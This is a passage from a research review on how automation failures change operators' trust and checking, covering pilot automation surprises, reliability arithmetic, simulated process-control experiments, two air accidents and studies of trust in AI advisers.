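| 3,360 flights, 30 surprises | 99.08% | 99.05% | Rises from 0.92% to 0.95% |

The pilot in the last row has flown for ten years at the rates in *Models of Automation Surprise*, which are 28 flights a month and, on average, one surprise every four months. Many surprises involve no failure, so "reliability" in that row means the share of flights without a surprise.

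A first failure lowers estimated reliability by seven percentage points after ten successes, but by only 0.02 points after 5,000. In both cases, the estimated failure rate nearly doubles. The drop in reliability depends mostly on how often the operator has used the system, while the proportional rise in the failure rate depends almost entirely on how many failures they have already seen. A second failure raises the estimated rate by about half, and a pilot's thirty-first surprise raises the estimated surprise rate by about 3%.

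How much a drop in reliability matters depends on the decision. A pilot choosing whether to switch on the autopilot tomorrow can ignore a drop from 99.98% to 99.96%. An airline that makes a million flights a year should care a good deal, because it would expect 400 failures instead of 200.

The formula assumes that uses are independent, with the same chance of failure each time, and that the system does not change. A software update can make thousands of earlier flights irrelevant, and so can a design flaw that appears only under certain conditions. The flight management system that turned the Dutch pilot's aircraft back will probably do so again whenever a crew enters a new approach in the same circumstances. A pilot who had never entered one in those circumstances had no evidence about how the system would respond, however many flights they had made. Afterwards, the pilot and colleagues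 who fly with the same equipment should expect the turn almost every time in those circumstances and hardly ever in others, a difference that an overall figure of 99% does not show.

A pilot may also have used a particular mode far fewer times than they have flown. If they have used it 40 times without trouble, one failure lowers its estimated reliability from 97.6% to 95.3%.

The order of successes and failures affects people's trust, although it makes no difference in the formula. In Sanchez's (2006) *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, people drove a simulated farm vehicle with a collision warning system whose errors came in the first half of the session, in the second half or throughout. The more recent the errors, the less reliable people thought the system was and the less they trusted it. Giving recent errors more weight makes sense if the system might have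 changed, but not if the system is unchanged and the recent errors are due to chance.

People may also react less to the number of errors than the formula implies. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

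The tool's chances of success were 83%, 67% and 50% according to the formula. Someone who cared only about their average winnings would have bid about 42, 33 and 25 cents. The actual bids started lower and fell only about a third as much. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the difference.

### How severe the error was

Counting failures treats minor and serious ones alike. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, 2025) lists severity, frequency and predictability as the features that usually determine how much an error affects trust, and notes that a minor error may reduce trust very little. In Lee and Moray's equation for trust in the pasteurisation plant, a larger pump fault also produces a larger loss of trust.

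The evidence on severity is mixed. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which severe errors damaged trust the most, but also work proposing that any noticeable error reduces trust by about the same amount. The paper's own experiment comes unusually close to testing a single failure, because its 364 participants saw 14 images with the verdicts of an AI classifier that made one mistake or none. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators of social media for children.

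Every mistake was a false alarm about something harmless. Another 117 people had judged beforehand which false alarms would be severe. Freel and colleagues conclude that the severity and timing of a mistake both affected trust, even though accuracy was the same in every condition with a mistake. However, participants rated their trust only once, after the last image, so the experiment compares groups and cannot show how far anyone's trust fell. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people.

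In *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate 20 mistakes by a household robot from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Putting a phone in the toaster instead of charging it averaged 6.2, and putting a drink on the wrong side of the table averaged 2.6. People disagreed widely about some others, such as bringing an orange instead of coffee, which averaged 4.0 but received ratings from 1 to 7. An error that an experimenter considers severe may therefore seem trivial to some participants.

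Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2017), in *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust*, used an illustrated story in which a robot did ten household tasks, either correctly or with small or big errors. At the end, participants had to decide whether to trust the robot in an imaginary emergency. They lost more trust when the errors were bigger.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the consequences, because a robot that toasts a phone does more damage than one that misplaces a drink but also seems far less competent. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to keep the mistake the same and change only its consequences, for example by having the robot drop the same cup on a carpet or on a person.

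Rossi and colleagues cite Muir and Moray's argument that accumulated small errors damage people's view of a machine more, and for longer, than one big error. If that is right, dozens of minor surprises over a career could affect a pilot's trust more than one alarming approach, and the Dutch survey's question about the latest surprise would miss most of the effect.

### Harm done and harm avoided

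The picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues allows a closer comparison, because the same kind of mistake by the aid could have different results. In each round, participants answered alone, saw the aid's suggestion, and then gave a final answer.

| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
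| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Trust fell 5.0 points when a wrong suggestion led people to give up a right answer, but 3.7 points when they ignored it. Yang and colleagues attribute this statistically significant difference (p = 0.01) to outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. They consider it irrational because the aid was equally wrong in both cases.

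This may be too harsh, because an aid whose mistakes are easy to catch deserves more trust than one whose mistakes go unnoticed. Participants also chose whether to follow the aid's suggestion. They were probably more likely to follow it when they felt unsure of their memory or already trusted the aid more, and higher initial trust can fall further.

Mistakes that people caught still reduced their trust about three-quarters as much as mistakes that ruined their answers. Actual harm also cannot explain most of the losses of trust in the Dutch survey. Seventy-four pilots reported some loss of trust, but at most about 18 surprises led to an undesired aircraft state. So at least 56 pilots, or roughly a third of those with a harmless surprise, lost some trust without any loss of safety margin.

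*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* describes another experiment, in which 35 university students matched rotated shapes and an automated aid checked the answers they chose. Trust fell most when the aid confirmed a wrong answer, and the next largest drop came when it rejected a right one. Confirming wrong answers also led to the worst final results, presumably because students had no reason to look again. For each combination of a student's first answer and the aid's response, trust fell further if the final answer was wrong.

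None of these students came close to serious harm, whereas pilots in a near miss do. Suppose, for illustration, that an automation mode fails once in 5,000 flights and crews catch the failure 99 times in 100, so that harm follows once in 500,000 flights. A crew who catch it only by luck might reasonably conclude that crews would miss it one time in ten. That makes harm ten times as likely, although the failure rate has hardly changed. A pilot can therefore sensibly lose a lot of trust after an event that damaged nothing. The captain of the 787 that turned early towards high terrain judged the event by what might have happened.

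A Dutch pilot who narrowly avoided an accident might have given the consequences the same mild rating as a pilot who was puzzled for a second. Near misses could therefore explain some of the loss of trust after surprises rated as mild, but this is an inference.

### Mistakes a person would not make

In a 2006 study, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested whether people lose more trust in automation when it fails at something they find easy. Participants searched for a target with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it missed targets or gave false alarms, either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. Parasuraman and Manzey cite this study on single failures.

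In both experiments, participants who had seen the aid make mistakes on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials and disagreed with it more often there. They also began to report targets on weaker evidence and performed worse overall. The aid's misses and false alarms had similar effects.

In the first experiment, participants seriously misjudged the aid that missed only easy targets. It caught all the difficult ones, where people most needed help. Participants apparently assumed that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for a machine, so an aid that failed on an easy target would be hopeless on a difficult one. That assumption is reasonable when judging a human colleague but can be badly wrong about a machine.

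Yang and colleagues found weaker evidence for the same effect. When the aid and the final answer were both wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's first answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Anthis and colleagues also expected easy errors to reduce trust more than hard ones. They gave some participants errors on the simplest diagrams and others errors on the most complex ones. Average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Easy errors did lower participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, so these errors may have affected attitudes more than bids.

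People may accept strange errors if they can see the pattern. Participants saw the diagrams in roughly increasing or decreasing order of complexity, which made it easy to notice that the tool failed on the simple ones. Madhavan and colleagues similarly recommended giving operators specific information about an aid's limits.

An autopilot that turns away from the runway makes a mistake that no trained pilot would make on purpose. Based on Madhavan and colleagues' findings, such a mistake should greatly reduce trust, even in situations where the autopilot does well. But the Dutch pilot knew the rule behind the turn and could see where it applied. That may be why such surprises did little damage to trust among pilots who understood them. The survey didn't ask whether pilots would have avoided the mistake themselves, so this too is an inference.

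### What the operator blames

An operator can blame a surprise on their own input, on the circumstances or on the automation. Only the last clearly counts against the automation. Drivers in the German experiments who knew that large white surfaces could stop the car lost hardly any trust when this happened. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, attribute this to transparency, meaning what drivers knew about how the system works. That knowledge also gave drivers a circumstance to blame that they could expect to be rare.

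Operators who blame themselves for a failure should likewise lose less trust in the automation, but still lose some. If a pilot presses the wrong button because two buttons look alike, the automation has carried out the command correctly, but the system's design still makes such mistakes likely.

People also tend to credit themselves for good results and blame something else for bad ones. Yang and colleagues use this self-serving bias to explain why a correct suggestion raised trust about as much when people followed it and got the answer right (+1.9) as when they ignored it and got the answer wrong (+1.6). They think people who followed the suggestion gave the aid too little credit. Other explanations are possible, and the experiment did not ask participants who or what they credited or blamed. If pilots have the same bias, some will blame the automation for their own errors and lose more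 trust in it than they should.

Self-blame cannot explain most of the steady trust in the Dutch survey. Trust did not change for 106 pilots, but only about 43 pilots in the whole survey named wrong manual input as a cause, so at least about 63 of the 106 did not mention their own input. Some of the pilots who blamed a malfunction but reported no loss of trust may have thought the fault was too rare to matter, or confined to one aircraft that an engineer would soon repair. The questionnaire did not record such reasons.

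### From one component to the rest

A failure reduces trust more overall if people take it as evidence about other equipment. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. In the scenario given to some of them, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot announced that the automation had failed but there was no emergency. These participants had less trust than a control group in the mask system, and also in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens. For most of this other equipment, the difference was nearly as large as for the masks.

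Winter and colleagues consider it somewhat illogical for passengers to lose trust in the landing gear after the masks fail, because the devices work independently. But passengers know almost nothing about the landing gear except that the same airline maintains it. If the masks failed because of poor maintenance, it makes sense to worry about the landing gear too. A pilot has separate experience of each system, so a faulty mask should barely reduce trust in landing gear that has worked thousands of times.

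The loss of trust in experiments with aircraft gauges is harder to defend on these grounds. Winter and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants supervised four gauges, each with its own automated aid, and were told accurately how reliable each aid was. One unreliable aid still lowered their trust in the others. In a similar experiment with eight gauges, false alarms lowered trust in the other aids more than misses did, perhaps because a false alarm interrupts everything else the operator is doing.

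Losing trust in one component can even raise trust in others. In the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, trust in the faulty living-room lights fell from 47 to 21 on a 100-point scale among students with a single voice assistant. Their trust in the bedroom lights rose from 45 to 68, and their trust in the kitchen and dining-room lights rose almost as much. Those lights had worked perfectly throughout, so students had trusted them too little at first. Longer experience alone doesn't explain the rise, because students with four separate assistants had just as much experience and their trust in the working lights stayed about the same. A faulty component may make the others look better by comparison, at least when the same voice reports on all of them.

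Doubt about one component may be less likely to spread to the whole system when people have more time to learn the system and to make decisions. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three studies of this question ran over several days, and that those three are among the few in which distrust stayed with the faulty component. They also suggest that people are more likely to treat a system as a whole when they are under time pressure or have another task to do. Airline pilots have had years to form separate opinions of lateral and vertical navigation, which should keep doubt about one from spreading to the other. But during a rushed approach, even an experienced crew may stop making such distinctions and disconnect everything. The Dutch survey used a single trust rating, so it cannot show whether either of these happened.

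## Does a change in trust change what operators do?

A pilot who trusts lateral navigation (LNAV) less after a surprise can check the active waypoint more often, override a single turn, or switch the mode off for the rest of the flight. Checking takes a glance, but switching LNAV off leaves the crew to steer by hand, so a small loss of trust might lead only to more checking. It might also not change what the pilot does, because trust is only one reason pilots use automation.

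Operators' self-confidence also affects whether they use automation. Balfe and colleagues note that in experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, people who had more confidence in themselves than in the automation tended to work by hand. But when faults made the plant too hard to manage by hand, participants turned to the automation even though it was unreliable.

Pilots' trust ratings can be poor predictors of how much they use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators do four simulated flying tasks at once, with the option of handing any of them to automation. The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each five-minute trial. Neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on. The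 aviators handed over tracking and fuel management more readily than radio calls, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high.

With only 17 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, so five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference or care about it. Still, if use depended strongly on rated trust, the experiment should have shown some sign of it.

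### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Researchers in Berlin have measured checking directly, using the simulated spacecraft and diagnostic aid from Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment. The tank levels and gas flows that would confirm or contradict the aid's diagnosis stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and the computer records each click. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings an operator needs to check each diagnosis, and they measure checking as the share of those readings the operator opens.

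Bahner, Hueper and Manzey gave half their participants some wrong diagnoses during training and only warned the others that the aid could fail. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked more thoroughly, but still less than the standard required. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of all participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test.

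In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different failure in training. They warned all participants that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Failure during the test | Only warned | Met missed alarms in training |
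|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm: overlooked the fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm: overlooked the fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis: followed it | About 74% | About 74% |

Before the first missed alarm, participants who had met such failures in training opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid reported nothing wrong, compared with about 14 for the others. The warned group's improvement from 80% to 22% is unusually direct evidence of how one failure changes behaviour. The second missed alarm probably wasn't just easier to spot, because the other group did no better on it than on the first. But each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are rough, and the researchers didn't ask for trust ratings.

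The improvement did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. About 17 of the 23 people in the analysis followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the aid had already failed to alert each of them to at least two faults, including the one just before. During the first nine faults, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught it.

Bahner and colleagues welcome this as a sign that people can judge each function of a system separately. That is a generous reading, because the same computer program raised the alarms and made the diagnoses. A failure of one function was therefore some reason to check the other more carefully. People who doubt only the function that has failed can miss a later failure in another.

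It is hard to explain why so many more people followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment than in the earlier one. Nobody in this experiment had met a wrong diagnosis in training, whereas half the earlier participants had and the other half had only been warned. Yet even if all the earlier participants who followed the wrong diagnosis came from the warned half, they would make up 42% of that half, compared with 74% of participants in this experiment. Small samples could account for some of the gap. The missed alarms may also have drawn people's attention away from the diagnoses.

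### Checking after trust has recovered

The Dutch survey could not show whether pilots whose trust was unchanged had started to check more, but an experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that they may have. Reichenbach and colleagues took their results on trust from this same experiment with 88 engineering students, which also recorded what the students checked.

While their trust slowly recovered, students who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. Neither group's rate changed significantly over time. The researchers conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust ratings.

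More checking seems to have helped students reject wrong advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had already seen it fail followed its advice, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. These counts include the two groups that saw only five correct diagnoses before this last failure.

But students checked nearly everything whether or not they had an early failure, so the lasting difference was only about five percentage points. Two hours of practice also can't show whether the habit would last through months of trouble-free flying.

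The results give less support to the other half of the integrated model, in which uneventful experience leads people to check less. Among students who had not experienced an early failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only 3 of 22 did so after 20. The model predicts an increase, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps 20 correct diagnoses are too few to make people check less.

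### Looking without seeing

Operators can open a reading without taking it in. In their other experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students an aid that made 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of 14 students who worked without an aid did so correctly.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. According to the log, students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because the figures did not fit the diagnosis. Those who followed the aid went through the readings at their normal pace.

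The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each of the 88 students had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to check it, but four of those five could not report them correctly. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without a clear reason.

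A loss of trust could therefore make an operator look more often without making them much better at catching errors. Clicks and eye movements also give researchers only limited evidence about checking, because a pilot who looks at the active waypoint on every approach may still miss the one time it is wrong.

### When is it sensible not to check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers diagnosed complacency. An operator who seldom looks at a system that seldom fails may be dividing their attention well. Even an ideal operator with several instruments to watch would miss some failures while looking elsewhere, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. On this view, researchers need a standard of good monitoring before they can call an operator complacent.

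The Berlin group accepted the point and built its experiments around such a standard. As the 42 students gained experience with the aid, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they went on opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues therefore regard the change mostly as efficiency, whereas a simple count of clicks would have suggested growing complacency.

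The students also checked less when checking was more work. They completed 97.6% of the steps for faults that needed only two readings, but 91.1% for faults that also required trying controls and watching the effect. The students whose aid carried out repairs for them skipped the most steps for these harder faults.

However, this standard covers what an operator must look at to be certain of a diagnosis, not whether certainty is worth the effort. The researchers told the students to check every diagnosis, but paid each of them €70, apparently regardless of performance. A student who skipped a slow check on an aid that had been right 18 times in a row was disobeying instructions, but the time saved may have been worth the risk of an error. The standard therefore only partly answers Moray and Inagaki. Their argument does not excuse looking without seeing, though, because students who did that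 spent time on a check and gained nothing from it.

### What a check is worth

To decide whether a check is worthwhile, one needs to compare its cost with the harm it prevents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies this kind of reasoning to a related choice, whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its method uses the chance of a failure, the chances that the person and the machine will each miss it or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of the results. A much simpler version is enough to show how trust and checking can come apart:

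> check when p × C > k

Here **p** is the chance of a failure that the check would catch, **C** is the cost of that failure if nobody catches it, and **k** is the cost of the check.

The Dutch survey gives a rough estimate of p. It found about one surprise per 112 flights, and about one surprise in ten led to an undesired aircraft state, so such a state occurs about once in 1,120 flights. Checking once per flight is then worthwhile if the harm from an undesired state is more than 1,120 times the burden of one check. If a check takes five seconds, 1,120 checks take about 93 minutes, so preventing one undesired state would have to be worth more than that much of a pilot's attention.

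| Situation | Chance per flight | A check pays if the event costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight | 1 in 1,120 | 1,120 checks |
| The chance of the event doubles | 1 in 560 | 560 checks |
| Average flight, but the check catches only half of the events | 1 in 1,120 | 2,240 checks |
| A situation in which the event happens half the time | 1 in 2 | 2 checks |

Suppose a pilot thinks of an undesired state as a small altitude error that is as bad as having to make 500 checks. By the rule, checking on every flight isn't worthwhile. After a surprise that nearly ends in a collision with high ground, the pilot decides that the average undesired state is as bad as 5,000 checks. Checking on every flight is now well worthwhile, although the pilot still believes that the automation goes wrong once in 1,120 flights. A severe event can thus justify more checking while perceived reliability stays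 the same. If this pilot thinks of trust as a judgement of reliability, they could honestly report that their trust did not change, even though they now check on every flight.

Trust can also change without changing what a pilot should do. A pilot who comes to believe that undesired states are twice as common has good reason to trust the automation less. But if the harm from one such state equals the effort of 500 checks, checking is still not worthwhile, and if it equals the effort of 5,000, the pilot should have been checking all along. The new belief changes what the pilot should do only if the harm equals the effort of between 560 and 1,120 checks. Ratings may predict behaviour so poorly partly because a person's trust can change a lot without making a different action the better one.

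The last row of the table is closer to the case of the aircraft that turns back, where the benefit of glancing at the active waypoint easily outweighs the effort. On a routine cruise, the same glance may be of almost no use. An experienced pilot gains more from knowing when to check than from checking a little more on every flight.

The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- No single check guards against every undesired state, so the chance that a particular check will help is lower than one in 1,120.
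- Crews already check their automation, and the survey counted only what happened despite those checks. A crew who stopped checking would probably have more undesired states.
- A look at one instrument takes attention from another. During a late runway change, the real cost of checking the flight plan may be a missed drop in airspeed.
- Finding a problem is useful only if there is still time to correct it.
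- Some undesired states lead to a small correction and a very few lead to a crash, so their average cost depends heavily on rare events that most pilots never experience.

Pilots can't run this calculation on every approach, so airlines make many checks standard procedure. A captain who reads back a mode change because the procedure requires it will do so whether or not an automation surprise the day before lowered their trust.

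### Expecting failures and catching them

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, found only a weak association between how well people's trust matched an aid's reliability and how well they did the task or caught the aid's mistakes. They were testing an assumption made in much of the research on trust, that well-calibrated operators will perform better. The aid's reliability moved in steps between 80% and 95%, upwards for some participants and downwards for others.

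Two things could explain this result. First, an aid that is right at least 80% of the time may always be worth following, so users who can tell 80% from 95% would have no reason to act differently from those who can't. Second, to catch an error, even users who know that an aid is wrong one time in ten need some sign that a particular answer is doubtful. Calibration might matter more with an aid whose accuracy ranged from excellent to useless.

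In an experiment by Vanessa Bowden and colleagues, participants acted as air traffic controllers, with automation that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft and failed only once. The researchers told participants how reliable to expect the automation to be, and for some of them the stated reliability changed during the session. Participants were better at detecting the failure when it happened during a period in which they expected lower reliability, even though they had not seen the automation fail before.

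Participants also trusted the automation less when they expected it to be less reliable, so lower trust coincided with better detection. This does not prove that lower trust improved detection, because the instructions could have affected trust and detection separately, for example by telling people when to look. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because a warning about a particular time or situation gives an operator something to act on.

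What operators can check the automation against also matters. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) concerns simulated air traffic control in which people use two kinds of automation together. The more advanced kind does more of the deciding, while the simpler kind leaves more of it to the controller. Having the simpler kind as well could help people notice when the more advanced kind fails, provided the simpler one still works, but it could make things worse if both fail. An operator who responds to a surprise by checking one automated system against another may therefore gain false confidence if the two share a weakness.

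### Two accidents

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, wrongly indicated that the aircraft was almost on the runway. In response, the autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on the glide path, and the speed fell until the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing nine people.

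The Dutch Safety Board found in its 2010 report that the same altimeter fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous eight landings. The earlier crews dealt with it and landed safely. On the last flight, the crew had signs during the approach that the altimeter was faulty, but did not treat the fault as a serious problem. They left the autothrottle on and did not notice in time that the speed was too low.

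This was over-reliance, because the stakes of an approach close to the ground justify constant attention to airspeed. Whether the crew trusted the automation too much in general is less clear. They may well have distrusted the altimeter, but the manuals did not make clear that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter, so the crew had no obvious reason to distrust the autothrottle too. The aircraft had also joined the glide path from above and needed to lose speed and height, so idle engines looked normal at first. As in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, doubting only the faulty part did not protect against what happened next.

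The earlier faults could have made the crew more careful only if somebody had told them. Failures affect the trust of people who see or hear about them, and airline crews seldom fly the same aircraft two days in a row. A fault that recurs every few landings can therefore look like a one-off to each crew that encounters it.

The mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, is a case of under-reliance. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which coordinates instructions between two aircraft so that one climbs and the other descends. An air traffic controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction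 and also descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew rejected correct advice from TCAS. They had a few seconds to choose between conflicting orders from TCAS and the controller, and the rules and manuals of the time were unclear about which took priority. A captain could have trusted TCAS and still followed the controller, believing that this was the correct procedure. The German investigators did not trace the crew's decision to an earlier failure that had destroyed their trust.

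## Trust after an error by an AI adviser

The automation in both accidents followed fixed rules, and each crew had other information to check it against. People who ask an AI system for advice often have much less information to check it against. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a wrong answer in the same fluent prose as a right one, and users who don't already know the answer may be unable to tell the difference. In experiments, trust in an AI adviser falls after an error that users recognise, though it can recover quickly, and errors that nobody points out may not affect trust.

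### Abandoning the better forecaster

The best-known evidence that people turn against an adviser for its mistakes comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which predates chatbots. It reports five studies in which people chose whether to tie a bonus for accuracy to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first study, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each, while others saw none. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

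People who had seen the model make forecasts chose it less often, even when it had forecast better than they had. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion", and argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but seeing a human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one.

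This evidence concerns repeated errors rather than a single failure. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts. In the first study, the bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth, and the model would have earned an average of $1.78 out of $10, so fewer than one in five of its forecasts were that close. Losing some confidence in it was sensible, but preferring the human forecasts was a mistake, because they would have earned $1.38. The size of the errors also seems to matter. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up, reports that the aversion disappeared as the error that participants learned about became smaller.

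### A confidently wrong answer

Some AI systems state how confident they are in each answer. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when this stated confidence is misleading. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the AI was right. The questions had invented premises, so participants had little besides the stated confidence to guide them.

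The AI was normally right 70% of the time and stated higher confidence when it was right. After ten questions answered this way, some participants saw one or more wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence.

| Confidently wrong answers | Change in average bet afterwards | Average bet on the last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents |
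| 5 | −1.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 5.8 cents |

The drop after one confident error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). After five errors, bets were still low at the end, 45 normal questions later. Participants had typically seen about three ordinary errors before the confident one, so they already knew the AI was fallible, just as the Dutch pilots knew their automation could surprise them.

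The bets are an imperfect measure of trust, because a participant who was certain that the AI was wrong could also bet ten cents. They measure how well people thought they could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A misleading confidence figure makes it harder to tell them apart.

### One bad investment tip

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, came closer to testing a single failure. They gave 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds three rounds of advice about imaginary investments. The adviser was either a human expert or an AI system. In the second round, about two-thirds of the participants learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Half of these participants received an explanation of what had gone wrong and what the adviser could not have predicted.

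Compared with people whose adviser was right throughout, the error cost about 0.95 points of trust on a seven-point scale. By the end of the third round the loss had gone:

| Group | Trust after round 1 | Trust after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, with explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

Han and Ko credit the explanation with helping trust to recover. But the two groups that encountered an error started and finished with almost the same level of trust, so any large difference between them must have been in the second-round ratings. If people read the explanation before giving those ratings, it may have reduced the drop in trust. If they read it afterwards, the groups already differed before the explanation. Either way, trust also recovered after one more round in the group that received no explanation.

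The paper also describes trust in AI as unusually sensitive to errors, but trust in the human adviser did not follow a significantly different course, so the results don't support that comparison. The lack of a significant difference conflicts with algorithm aversion, though a single loss-making fund is very different from a long run of imprecise forecasts. Participants risked no money of their own, and the study measured reliance only as an intention to keep using the service. That intention also fell after the error.

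### Errors that nobody points out

In all of these experiments, participants found out when the adviser was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026) tested how much finding out matters, and measured both what people did and how they rated the adviser. Students answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible.

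In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer in one group and for the wrong answer in another. In the fifth, it argued against every student's own answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Last question | Did students learn the truth after each conversation? | Won over after four right answers | Won over after four wrong answers |
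|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | Student was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the adviser's influence (the gap in the last row could be due to chance). The third experiment is the strongest evidence for this, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, whereas they ran the first two experiments at different times.

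Even with feedback, many students who were unsure of their answer still deferred to an adviser that had been wrong all four times. When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can do the opposite of what it says. But four errors are little evidence that an adviser is always wrong.

Students who got no feedback were somewhat suspicious of the misleading adviser. On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser was wrong, they gave it 4.0 and the accurate one 3.0, yet both were equally persuasive. In the Berlin experiments with a simulated spacecraft, a failure changed people's checking for longer than it changed their trust. The students' ratings differed slightly between advisers but their behaviour did not, perhaps because they had no readings to check during a conversation.

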